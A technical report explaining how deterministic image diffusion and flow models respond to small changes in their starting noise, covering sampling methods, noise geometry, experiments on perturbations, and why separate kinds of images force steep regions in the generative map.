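# Sensitivity of image diffusion models to small changes in their starting noise, and how bisection search finds it

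## How an image diffusion model turns noise into a picture

An image diffusion model generates a picture by starting from an array of random numbers, called the starting noise, and removing noise from it step by step. Most small changes to the starting noise barely alter the picture, but in a few narrow places they change what it shows. In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) moved the starting noise about one hundred-thousandth of the way towards another noise, and the picture changed from a mountain to a lion.

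### Learning to remove noise

Training begins with real pictures and spoils them. Take a picture x₀, written as an array of numbers, and an array ε of the same shape whose entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (Gaussian noise). Then mix the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

The quantity ᾱ is the signal fraction. The picture is almost clean when ᾱ is near 1 and almost pure noise when it is near 0. The index t just numbers the noise levels, and there are often 1,000 of them. This forward process involves no learning.

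The learned part is a neural network that receives the noisy array, the noise level and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt. Its output is an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, describe the training loop: draw a picture, a noise level and some noise, mix them, and penalise the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because the mixing equation rearranges to

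x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

This x̂₀ is the clean estimate. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so a well-trained network's clean estimate approximates the mean of all the pictures that could have produced the noisy array. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) uses this property to define a diffusion model. If a mountain and a lion are equally compatible with a very noisy array, the estimate with the lowest expected error is a blur halfway between them. As the noise decreases, one of the two comes to dominate the average.

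### Sampling with and without fresh noise

Generation runs from noise to picture. At each step the sampler computes the clean estimate and then mixes it with noise again, a little less than before. The question is which noise to put back. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gave a family of samplers governed by one number, η. At η = 0 the sampler puts back the noise that the network has just estimated:

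x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε̂

No random number enters after the start. This is DDIM, named after the paper. At η = 1 the sampler replaces part of the estimated noise with a new random draw at every step, which gives back the older procedure known as DDPM. Both use the same trained network. (The paper writes α for what most later work calls ᾱ.)

With DDIM, the finished image depends only on the starting noise. Song and colleagues varied the number of steps and found that 20-step images often shared their high-level features with 1,000-step images from the same starting noise, differing mainly in detail. They also ran the procedure backwards, from test photographs to noise, and then forwards again to reconstruct the photographs. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the mean squared error per value was 0.014 with 10 steps each way and 0.0001 with 500, so the process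 loses very little information when the steps are small.

Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Seed, Different Picture?* that this stability across step counts has limits. In FLUX.1-dev, a large text-to-image model, cutting the steps from 50 to 4 can change a person's identity as well as the colours and layout. Any experiment on sensitivity to noise therefore has to keep the number of steps fixed.

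What happens as the steps become infinitely small? Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, answered with the probability-flow equation:

dx = [f(x,t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ₓ log p_t(x)] dt

Here f describes how the forward process shrinks the picture, g sets how fast it adds noise, and p_t is the probability density of noisy arrays at time t. The gradient term, called the score, points towards more probable arrays. The network supplies it as −ε̂/√(1−ᾱ). Solving the equation backwards in time turns noise into images. With a perfect network and a perfect solver, the arrays at every noise level, including the finished pictures, have the same distribution as under the random process, although individual runs differ. DDIM is one way to solve such an equation in finite steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song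 and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole family of diffusion models this way, as a velocity field that transports noise to data. It also covers models trained to travel the same path in one or a few steps, usually by imitating a slower model.

If the sampler does add fresh noise, the starting noise may hardly matter. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) generated faces in 250 steps, controlling the starting noise and the noise added later separately. They compared the images by cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrays pointing the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. Images that shared the later noise had an average similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.02 for images that did not. When the later noise was shared, using a different starting noise lowered the similarity only from 0.93 to 0.89. The networks were small, but the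 pattern also held for others trained on butterfly photographs and with standard DDPM sampling. Small changes to the starting noise are therefore not very interesting in such a sampler, since even replacing it entirely has little effect.

This report covers only deterministic samplers. When the model, prompt, sampler and sampler settings are fixed, the entire computation is a function G, called the generative map, that takes a starting noise z to an image G(z).

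One of those settings is guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence. In the usual form the network runs twice per step, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

v_g = v_c + (g−1)(v_c − v_u)

The subscripts c and u mark the outputs with and without the prompt. At g = 1, the prompt has its ordinary effect. At g = 5, the value used in the mountain-and-lion experiment, the difference between the two outputs is added four more times. Dhariwal and Nichol used an earlier form of guidance that steered the image with a separate image classifier. Some newer models, including FLUX.1-dev, are trained to produce the guided output in a single pass.

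### Flow models and the second noise scale

Most of the large models of 2026 are flow models, such as FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They mix picture and noise along a straight line:

x_σ = (1−σ) · x₀ + σ · ε

During sampling, the noise level σ falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image). At each step, the network estimates the velocity v = ε − x₀, where ε is the noise and x₀ is the clean image. Subtracting σv from the current noisy image x_σ gives an estimate of the clean image. Standard sampling is deterministic.

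Results on older models come in terms of ᾱ and results on newer ones in terms of σ, so comparing them needs a conversion. What matters is the ratio of noise to signal in the mixture. As *Noise Schedule Design for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows, arrays from two schedules with the same ratio differ only by a constant factor. Setting the two ratios equal gives

σ/(1−σ) = √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ), or ᾱ = (1−σ)² / ((1−σ)² + σ²)

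| Noise level σ | Noise-to-signal ratio | Signal fraction ᾱ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The ᾱ scale compresses the noisy end so much that the range from σ = 1 to σ = 0.9 fits between ᾱ = 0 and ᾱ = 0.012. The constant factor also matters when someone perturbs a half-finished array. At σ = 0.5 the flow-model array is about 0.71 times the size of its older counterpart, so a perturbation of length 1 in the first corresponds to one of length 1.41 in the second. Some papers use a third convention, x₀ + σε, where σ can exceed 1 and equals the ratio in the middle column.

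### The compressed image and its decoder

Some diffusion models work directly on pixels. Many of the better-known ones work on a compressed version of the picture, which a separately trained network called a decoder then expands into pixels. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) compares models of both kinds. For pictures of 256×256 pixels, one of its pixel models handles 196,608 numbers, and one that works on compressed pictures handles 4,096.

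Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model that produced the mountain and the lion, works on an array of 4×64×64 = 16,384 numbers. The starting noise, the partly denoised arrays and the finished compressed image all have this shape. The decoder then turns the compressed image into a 512×512 colour picture, which has 786,432 numbers, 48 times as many.

Researchers use "latent" for several parts of a diffusion model. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) lists parts that could be called the "latent space", including the starting noise, the text representation and the compressed image, which behave quite differently from one another. In work on sensitivity, "latent space" usually means the space of starting noises.

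### Changing the seed, the noise or a half-finished array

The seed is an integer that a random number generator expands into the whole noise array. Neighbouring integers give unrelated arrays, so changing the seed from 42 to 43 changes all 16,384 numbers at once and doesn't show how sensitive the model is to small changes in the noise. Changing the seed is the standard way to get variety. To get five pictures of tulips, *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) explains, one draws five independent noises and runs each with the same prompt. If the sampler adds fresh noise along the way, the seed normally fixes those later draws too, so repeating a seed can reproduce an image even when repeating the starting noise alone would not.

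To make a small change to the noise vector, the experimenter takes the original array and raises or lowers each number slightly, for example by 0.01. The seed is used only to generate the original array.

One can also stop the sampler partway, at σ = 0.6, nudge the partly denoised array and continue. The nudge can be as small as one made to the starting noise, but it tests only the rest of the run. Suppose the first part of the run doubles the gap between two neighbouring arrays and the second part multiplies it by five. A nudge to the starting noise then grows tenfold, while the same nudge at σ = 0.6 grows fivefold. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* describes a related experiment that is easily confused with this one. It restarts many times from the same half-finished image, with different random draws in the remaining steps, to measure how much of the outcome is not yet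 fixed at that noise level.

### Where the noises lie

The size of a change to the starting noise can be judged against the length (norm) of the noise itself. Each of the noise's D entries has mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum of their squares is close to D, and the length is close to √D. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, that is √16,384 = 128. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, so practically every starting noise has a length between 125 and 131 and lies in a thin shell far from the centre.

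Two independent noises are almost exactly at right angles, typically within a degree, so by Pythagoras the distance between them is about √(128² + 128²) = 181. The adjustment of 0.01 per number has a total length of 1.28, which is only 1% of the norm and 0.7% of the distance to an unrelated noise.

The thin shell causes trouble for anyone who wants a path from one noise to another. The obvious path is a straight line, but its midpoint has a length of only about 90.5, some fifty standard deviations below normal. Training at the highest noise level never exposed the network to such arrays, and the results can be useless. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, mention all-green images. The usual remedy is spherical interpolation, which follows the curve of the shell:

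z(w) = [sin(wθ) · z₁ + sin((1−w)θ) · z₂] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two noises, and w runs from 0 to 1. When θ is 90 degrees, the squares of the two weights add up to 1. If the two noises were drawn independently, their sum with these weights is also standard Gaussian noise, so every point on the path is a typical starting noise.

Another option is to take the straight line between two noises and rescale each point to the proper length. Lobashev and colleagues normalised their mixtures of three noises in a similar way. For two noises of equal length, rescaling traces the same arc as spherical interpolation, but equal steps along the line become steps about twice as long in the middle of the arc as at its ends. Comparisons of sensitivity along such a path should therefore use the actual distances.

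An array can have the right norm and still be unsuitable as starting noise. An array with 1 in all 16,384 places has a norm of exactly 128, but it is not noise. Bodin and colleagues fed constant arrays of the most likely norm to a Stable Diffusion model and to its flow-based successor, Stable Diffusion 3, and neither generated a sensible picture. Noises recovered by running a sampler backwards from a photograph may also be unsuitable as endpoints, a problem that freshly drawn noises avoid. In six models, Staniszewski and colleagues found that the entries of such recovered noises had average variances from 0.18 to 0.98, compared with 1 for true noise.

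### Measuring how much the picture changed

The distance between two noises is easy to compute, but it is harder to measure how different two pictures look. If a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes color. The pixel-by-pixel distance is then as large as it can be, but the picture looks the same.

A feature distance measures how much two pictures differ by comparing a vision network's outputs for them. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turns each picture into a list of numbers that depends mostly on what the picture shows. If two of these lists, treated as vectors, have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the distance between them is √(2 − 2×0.9) ≈ 0.45; at a similarity of 0.5 it is 1. Lobashev and colleagues relied mainly on CLIP. Duan and colleagues used DINO, which was trained on pictures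 without captions, and LPIPS, which compares a network's internal responses to two pictures and was calibrated against human judgements of similarity. These distances have different scales, so 0.4 in LPIPS cannot be compared with 0.4 in CLIP.

With distances at both ends, sensitivity becomes a ratio. The secant slope between two starting noises is

‖F(G(z₁)) − F(G(z₂))‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

where F is the vision network. Suppose that a mountain and a lion are 0.8 apart in CLIP distance. If they come from independent noises, 181 apart, the slope is 0.004. If they come from noises one hundred-thousandth of that distance apart, about 0.002, the slope is around 400. The pictures are equally different in the two cases, and only the second pair reveals a steep region.

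The Lipschitz constant of a function on a region is the smallest number that no secant slope there exceeds. It limits how much the output can change. If the constant is 0.02, a step of length 0.5 changes the output by at most 0.01. The S-shaped curve tanh(50x) rises by 2 between x = −1 and x = 1, which gives a secant slope of 1. Between −0.01 and 0.01 the secant slope is about 46, and the Lipschitz constant is 50. A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

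Any slope measured in an experiment is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Samples that are far apart can miss a steep region entirely, and nearly all samples are far apart in a space of 16,384 dimensions.

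## What small random changes to the noise usually do

A small random change to the starting noise usually changes the picture a little, and a change twice as large has about twice the effect. A mountain turning into a lion is an exception. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CCS*, measured this with four collections of photographs.

### The average response is close to a straight line

For each photograph, they ran DDIM backwards to find a starting noise z that reproduces it. They then mixed z with a fresh random noise ε by spherical interpolation and ran the sampler forwards again. Because independent noises are almost at right angles, the mixture is very nearly

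z′ = cos(C₀) · z + sin(C₀) · ε

The angle C₀ sets the size of the change, from 0, where the noise stays the same, to a right angle (1.57 radians), where ε replaces z completely. The experiments covered angles from 0 to 0.9 radians, or about 52 degrees. Most of these changes are not tiny. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an angle of 0.1 moves the noise by 12.8 and an angle of 0.9 moves it by 111, compared with a distance of 181 between unrelated noises.

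The photographs came from FFHQ (faces), CIFAR-10 (small images of animals and vehicles), CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) and fMoW (satellite images). Song and colleagues used models that work directly on pixels for FFHQ and CIFAR-10, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for CelebA-HQ and fMoW. For each photograph, they drew eight angles at random, generated 24 images at each angle and averaged their pixel-by-pixel distance from the photograph. Plotted against sin(C₀), these averages lay close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.995 for FFHQ, 0.988 for CIFAR-10, 0.959 for CelebA-HQ and 0.947 for fMoW.

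These figures measure how straight the lines are, not whether all noises are equally sensitive. Some photographs responded more strongly than others, so the experimenters fitted a separate slope and intercept to each one and removed those differences before computing R². The horizontal axis shows sin(C₀), but the distance the noise travels is proportional to 2 sin(C₀/2), and the two differ by 10% at an angle of 0.9. A line that is straight in sin(C₀) therefore has a secant slope, measured against that distance, about 10% lower at the far end than close to the photograph.

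Pixel distance also doesn't show when the subject of a picture changes. *Improved Immiscible Diffusion* (2025) gives a rough idea of when this happens. It started with one noise sample from which an ordinary DDIM model generated a cat, and added other Gaussian noise at various weights. At 10%, all ten pictures were still cats with no noticeable differences. At 20%, the changes were still hard to see. At 30%, a few pictures showed a different object. A 30% weight corresponds to an angle of about 0.3, well inside the range where the average response in CCS was nearly straight. The models were different, but the comparison suggests that a few pictures can change subject without causing a visible kink in the average response.

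The straight line makes it easy to control how varied a set of images is, which is the purpose of CCS (short for "controllable and constrained sampling"). The user supplies a photograph and a desired average distance from it. The method tries the angle halfway between 0 and a right angle, generates a batch of images and measures their average distance from the photograph. If that distance is too large, it continues with the lower half of the range, and otherwise with the upper half. The search usually took fewer than four rounds. This bisection looks for the angle that gives the desired average distance, not for a boundary between two pictures.

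Song and colleagues generated 120 images around each of 50 FFHQ photographs and compared the mean of each set with its photograph, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two pictures are closer. CCS scored 25.1 decibels, against 23.5 for the best alternative with the same target distance. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CelebA-HQ, the scores were 30.3 and 27.7.

The most obvious alternative, adding Gaussian noise to z without rescaling, did worst on FFHQ. It scored 18.9 decibels, and on MUSIQ, an automatic rating of image quality, it got 45.9 compared with 66.8 for CCS. Adding independent noise makes the array longer because the variances add up, so the sampler starts outside the thin shell where real starting noises lie. The term "small random change" is ambiguous, because the same random numbers do much less harm when the experimenter also shrinks the original noise to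 keep the array's length about the same.

### The theory behind the line allows steep regions

Song and colleagues also derived the linear response mathematically. With a perfect network, one DDIM step has the form

L_t(x) = η_t · x + λ_t · ∇ log p_t(x)

where η_t and λ_t are fixed numbers and the gradient is the score. If x moves by a small amount δ in the direction u, the output of the step moves by about δ(η_t I + λ_t H_t)u. Here I is the identity matrix and H_t is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of log p_t. The next step multiplies this movement by a matrix of its own, and so on to the end of the run. The product of all these matrices is J(z), and

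G(z + δu) = G(z) + δ · J(z)u + o(δ)

The last term is an error that becomes negligible compared with δ as δ goes to zero, so for small enough δ, doubling the change to the noise roughly doubles the change to the picture.

Every differentiable function is nearly straight over a small enough range, but that range can be tiny. The curve tanh(50x) from the previous section, for example, is nearly straight only within about 0.01 of its centre. The derivation requires only that log p_t be smooth, and it gives no lower limit on the size of the range.

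Another result covers changes of any size. It bounds the change in the output by the change in the input times exp(∫C(t)dt), where C(t) is a Lipschitz constant for the sampler's velocity at time t. But this factor can be enormous. If the integral is 10, the bound allows the gap between two noises to grow 22,000-fold, so it doesn't rule out a small change in the noise producing a very different image.

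The paper acknowledges that the linear approximation might break down as the noise decreases if the data fall into separate clusters with little between them. It responds that a late step cannot change much, because the network's output is bounded and gets a weight close to zero near the end of sampling. This is a fair point about late steps, but it doesn't cover the middle of the run, and small effects compound. Fifty steps that each widen a gap by 10% widen it 117-fold. The evidence for a nearly linear response over large distances comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

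### Some directions matter far more than others

J(z) is a matrix, so its effect depends on the direction of the change. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, worked with a simplified case in which this dependence has an exact formula. They assumed a denoiser that is linear, so that all it can learn from the training pictures is their mean μ and their covariance Σ, a matrix that records how the pixel values vary together. If sampling starts from a high enough noise level, the generative map becomes

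G(z) = μ + Σ^(1/2) · z

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are perpendicular directions, and the pictures have some variance λ along each one. The formula multiplies the noise along that direction by √λ, because the noise has variance 1 in every direction and the finished pictures should have variance λ. Suppose λ is 4 in one direction and 0.0004 in another. The multipliers are then 2 and 0.02, so the same small change to the noise changes the picture a hundred times as much in the first direction as in the second.

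The formula approximates real networks surprisingly well, even though they are not linear. Wang and colleagues trained two types of network on each of two sets of 30,000 faces, with no face in both sets. From the same starting noise, all four networks generated similar faces, and the formula's output resembled them too.

They then altered the noise along chosen directions in a network trained on 64×64-pixel faces. Amplifying the noise along the 50 directions with the highest variance caused visible artefacts, while damping it gave a neatly cut-out face on a grey background. Damping the top 200 directions made the faces plainer still. The same manipulations along the 200 directions with the lowest variance had hardly any visible effect, even though, for the same scaling factor, a change along 200 directions is typically twice as long as one along 50. The contrast is large, but the evidence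 is example pictures rather than measured distances.

In photographs, the high-variance directions are mostly broad patterns of light and dark, and the low-variance ones are fine detail. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this division in SDXL, a larger successor of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They sorted patterns into eight bands, from broad (low frequency) to fine (high frequency), and perturbed the starting noise in one band at a time. Each perturbation had length 1, less than 1% of the length of the noise. Averaged over 100 prompts, the effect on the output fell steadily from the broadest band to the finest, roughly as a power law.

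Their explanation tracks a perturbation through the run. At every moment, removing noise shrinks the perturbation equally at all frequencies, while the model's estimate of the clean image amplifies whatever looks like part of a picture. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so broad patterns stand out from the noise and fine ones don't. A good denoiser therefore keeps the broad patterns and suppresses the fine ones. The calculation is approximate because it treats each frequency separately and the network as locally linear, but the measurements in SDXL match it closely. Ye and colleagues use the result to search for better starting noises by varying only the low-frequency part.

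The direction of a small change also matters when it is made partway through sampling. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with Stable Diffusion in which changes faded over the remaining steps if they were in a random direction, but grew if they were along one of the main directions in which the sampling run was moving.

Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, proved a similar result for an idealised flow model. They assumed that the pictures lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that training pairs noises with pictures to minimise the average squared distance between them. Near the end of sampling, the part of a perturbation that points away from the surface shrinks in proportion to the noise level σ and disappears in the finished picture,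 while the part along the surface remains. A slightly different noise therefore gives a slightly different, clean picture. The proof covers only infinitesimal perturbations, so it doesn't show how far the noise can move before the picture changes abruptly.

Random changes to the noise usually have little effect because they fall mostly in directions where the model responds weakly. A 64×64 colour picture has 12,288 numbers, and a random change spreads evenly over all the directions, so only about 6% of its length falls within the 50 directions where the model responds most strongly.

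The linear formula doesn't explain steep regions, though. A linear map has the same slope everywhere along any given direction, so a model that followed the formula exactly could be more sensitive in some directions than in others, but it would be equally sensitive at every starting point. Steep regions must come from the part of the generative map that the formula leaves out, which is not small. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on separate sets of pictures disagreed much more than the linear theory predicted. They also found that with longer training, the networks' pictures first approached the formula's output and then drifted away from it.

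### Noise with the wrong statistics

Other changes to the noise ruin the picture because the result is no longer the kind of noise the network was trained to handle. Mao, Kotyan and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Synthetic Shifts to Initial Seed Vector Exposes the Brittle Nature* (2023). They generated 10,000 pictures for each setting, from prompts such as "A photo of a macaw", and counted how often an image classifier recognised the intended object. With ordinary noise, the classifier recognised it in 71.6% of the pictures.

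Adding 0.1 to every number in the starting noise lowered the score to 65.5%, and adding 0.2 lowered it to 6.4%. Multiplying every number by 1.2 lowered the score to 7.8%, and multiplying by 1.3 lowered it to zero.

These shifts are small for each number but large for the array as a whole. Mao and colleagues considered them slight because, with an offset of 0.2, the bell curve of the shifted numbers still overlaps the original one by 92%. But the array has 16,384 numbers, and their average normally differs from zero by only about 0.008. An average of 0.2 is some 26 standard deviations out, so such an array would essentially never arise by chance.

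They also tried what they called a random shift, in which every number gets its own addition, drawn evenly between 0 and some maximum. They noticed that accuracy fell half as fast as with a constant offset. There is a simple reason. Additions between 0 and 0.3 have an average of 0.15, so the random shift contains a constant offset of half its nominal size. Lining up the two sets of results by their average offset gives this:

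| Average offset | Accuracy, constant shift | Accuracy, random shift |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| −0.10 | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| −0.05 | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| 0 | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| +0.05 | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| +0.10 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| +0.15 | 33.2% | 33.1% |

The columns agree to within 0.2 percentage points. In the top and bottom rows, the random part of the shift moved the noise by a distance of about 11 and made no measurable difference to accuracy. The constant part caused all the loss of accuracy. A constant offset is also the broadest possible pattern, so it lies in the most sensitive part of the frequency range that Ye and colleagues measured.

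Rearranging the values in the starting noise can spoil the picture. When Mao and colleagues sorted the values within an 8×8 corner of the noise array, accuracy hardly changed. It dropped to 1.4% when they sorted a 32×32 corner, and to zero when they sorted the whole array. Sorting doesn't change the mean, spread or length of the noise, but neighbouring values are no longer independent.

GLIDE, an older model that works on pixels, was unaffected by random shifts of up to 0.3 in either direction, although its pictures were worse to begin with. Mao and colleagues saw a sharp jump in its first sampling step and suggested that this pulls abnormal noise back towards normal. GLIDE's sampler may also have added fresh noise during sampling, in which case the starting noise would have mattered little, as Emmerling and colleagues later found for other models. The comparison doesn't show whether working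 on pixels made GLIDE robust.

A constant offset can enter the starting noise unnoticed. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, found this when they averaged the noises recovered from many photographs of a subject such as tree frogs. An average of N independent noises is too short by a factor of √N, so they scaled it back to the normal length. This worked with a few photographs, but with dozens the generated images were badly degraded, even though the noise had the right length.

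The recovered noises shared a small bias that differed between channels, the 64×64 layers that make up the array in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Averaging cancels the random part of the noises but not the bias, and the rescaling then multiplies the bias by about √N. With 64 photographs, a bias of 0.03 becomes 0.24. One possible source is the training of Stable Diffusion 1.5, in which even the noisiest arrays still contain about 7% of the original picture's amplitude. But the problem persisted in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which doesn't have that flaw, so Landolsi and Kahl suspect several causes.

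One experiment tested whether the offset itself harms the picture or does so only through its effect on the denoising. In the top quarter of one starting noise array, it lowered one channel by an amount b and raised another by the same amount, which left the overall mean unchanged. The generated picture degraded as b increased. Applying the same change instead to the finished compressed image, just before the decoder, altered only the top quarter of the picture, and the difference was hardly noticeable until b was quite large. The decoder therefore copes well with such offsets, and the damage comes from the denoising network, which is sensitive to unusual input statistics.

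They address this by separating out each channel's mean, averaging those means without rescaling, and restoring only the remainder's length. In tests with ten classes of photographs, this prevented most of the quality loss, though some remained when N was large.

These failures can be mistaken for steep regions. If a picture degrades halfway between two noises, the path may simply have passed through abnormal noise. A real boundary has good pictures on both sides, made from typical noise. Checking the mean of each channel along the path takes almost no computation and reveals a hidden offset.

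### What an average can hide

A nearly straight average response describes a typical change well, but it is weak evidence about any individual path through the noise space. For example, along each of 100 random directions, the picture might stay exactly the same up to some distance and then jump to a different picture. If the jumps come at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, the average change rises in an almost perfectly straight line, although none of the pictures changed gradually.

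In real models, the pictures changed gradually when Song and colleagues followed single paths, raising the angle by 0.1 at a time. But a step of 0.1 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 12.8 long, over six thousand times the distance between the starting noises for the mountain and the lion. A picture could change abruptly within a step, and the images at either end would look the same as if the change had been smooth.

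Crossings are also hard to detect because they are rare. A short random step crosses a boundary only if it starts close to one and heads towards it. Suppose one step in a thousand crosses a boundary and changes the picture by 60 units, while the others change it by 10. The average change would be 10.05, too close to 10 to reveal the crossings. A sample of 192 images, the number CCS used per photograph, would have an 82% chance of containing no crossings.

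The average change limits how common large changes can be. If the average is 10, at most one step in six can produce a change of 60 or more. But the average doesn't limit how steep these jumps are, since a jump is steeper when the change happens within a smaller part of the step.

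## Why separate kinds of image force steep regions

A deterministic sampler that turns a single cloud of noise into two separate kinds of picture has to be steep somewhere. The steepness depends mainly on how rare the pictures between the two kinds are. In one dimension, it can be calculated exactly.

### Two Gaussians on a line

Suppose each picture is a single number. Half of the pictures are mountains, drawn from a Gaussian centred at −1, and half are lions, drawn from a Gaussian centred at +1. Both Gaussians have standard deviation s. The starting noise z is standard normal, and the sampler solves the probability-flow equation with a perfect network and infinitely small steps.

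In that equation the velocity depends only on position and time, so two runs that start apart never meet. The smaller of two starting noises therefore always gives the smaller output. The sampler also turns the noise distribution into the data distribution, and these two facts determine the entire map. The 30th percentile of the noise has to go to the 30th percentile of the data, because 30% of the runs lie below it from start to finish. In general,

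F(G(z)) = Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of noises below z and F(x) is the share of the data below x. Differentiating both sides gives the slope of the map:

G′(z) = φ(z) / p(G(z))

Here φ and p are the densities of the noise and the data. The slope is high wherever data are scarce, since the output has to travel a long way to cover the same amount of probability. By symmetry, the noise z = 0 goes to x = 0, halfway between the modes. The densities there are φ(0) = 1/√(2π) and p(0) = exp(−1/(2s²)) / (s√(2π)), so

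G′(0) = s · exp(1/(2s²))

| Spread s | Slope at the midpoint | Noises with an output between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 78 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 54,000 | 0.6% |

Narrowing the modes from s = 0.3 to s = 0.2 makes the midpoint almost 700 times as steep, but it also makes the steep part easier to miss. At s = 0.2, the output rises from −0.5 to 0.5 as the noise goes from −0.0078 to 0.0078, a secant slope of only 64. Within that range, the output rises from −0.1 to 0.1 over a noise interval just 0.0000085 wide, a secant slope of about 24,000. Someone who measured only the wider interval would underestimate the steepest slope by a factor of more than 800.

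The map is still continuous, and its slope is finite for every s above zero because the density at the midpoint is positive. The curve becomes a step, with −1 on one side and +1 on the other, only as s goes to zero. The boundary can also lie away from the middle of the noise. If lions made up only 10% of the data, it would be near z = 1.28, because 90% of noise values are below that.

### The rate of separation and the total slope

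Lobashev and colleagues use the same two Gaussians in their Proposition 4.1, but they calculate how fast two neighbouring runs move apart at one moment. Their forward process is

dx = −½βx dt + √β dW

where β sets the speed of the process and dW is a small random increment. After time t, the signal has shrunk by a factor m = exp(−βt/2). The two modes now sit at −m and +m, and each has variance S² = m²s² + 1 − m². Sampling runs this backwards with velocity

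v(x) = (β/2) · [x + d/dx log p_t(x)]

Two runs a tiny distance δ apart near x = 0 separate at the speed v′(0) · δ, so the calculation needs the second derivative of log p_t at the midpoint. A single Gaussian would contribute −1/S², which draws neighbouring runs together. Having two modes adds m²/S⁴, because the score just to the right of the midpoint is pulled towards the right-hand mode and the score just to the left towards the other. The rate of separation is therefore

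λ = (β/2) · (1 − 1/S² + m²/S⁴)

At the end of sampling, m = 1 and S = s, which gives the proposition:

λ = (β/2) · (1 + (1 − s²)/s⁴)

This number works like an interest rate. It gives the growth per unit of time at the last moment of the run, whereas the slope of the generative map is the growth over the whole run. Adding up λ from start to finish gives

∫ λ dt = 1/(2s²) + ln s

and the exponential of this is s · exp(1/(2s²)), the same slope that came from the percentiles.

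As the modes narrow, the total slope grows much faster than the final rate. Reducing s from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the final rate about fivefold, from 57β to 300β, but raises the total slope almost 700-fold. The final rate grows like 1/s⁴ and stays that large only for a time of about s²/β, so the slope grows exponentially in 1/s². The rate also depends on an arbitrary time scale. Doubling β doubles λ and halves the duration, which leaves the finished pictures unchanged.

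λ diverges as s goes to zero, which Lobashev and colleagues interpret as a sign of a phase transition, the physics term for an abrupt change such as freezing. This is correct in the limit, but at any fixed s both numbers are finite, and the final rate applies to very few runs. At s = 0.2, only about three runs in a million end within 0.1 of the midpoint.

### Any other map would be at least as steep

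*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proved that every map from Gaussian noise to such data, not just a diffusion model's, must be at least this steep.

The argument compares two boundaries. One is a surface in picture space midway between the lions and the mountains. The other is the matching boundary in noise space, which separates the noises that produce pictures on one side of the surface from those that produce pictures on the other. If each side has half of the probability, the boundary in noise space can't be small. By a classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the smallest possible one is a flat cut through the centre, and even there a thin layer of thickness h contains about 0.4h of the total probability.

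Suppose the map's Lipschitz constant is L. Noises within h of the boundary can only give pictures within Lh of the midway surface. A layer of thickness Lh in picture space must therefore hold at least 0.4h of the probability, or about 0.4/L per unit of thickness. If pictures near the midway surface are rarer than that, a map with this L can't have produced the data, and L must be larger.

For two round Gaussian modes with spread s and centres a distance D apart, the result is

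L ≥ s · exp(D²/(8s²) − q²/2)

where q is zero if the modes are equally common, and otherwise the point on the normal curve that divides the noise in the same proportions. With D = 2 and q = 0, the right-hand side is s · exp(1/(2s²)) again. The diffusion sampler in the example is exactly as steep as it has to be. Extra noise dimensions don't help, because the number of dimensions doesn't appear in the bound. Unequal modes help only slightly: a 90:10 split multiplies the bound by 0.44.

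Salmona and colleagues also proved that in one dimension the percentile map has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant for any data distribution whose density covers the whole line. They left open whether the corresponding map also has the smallest constant in higher dimensions.

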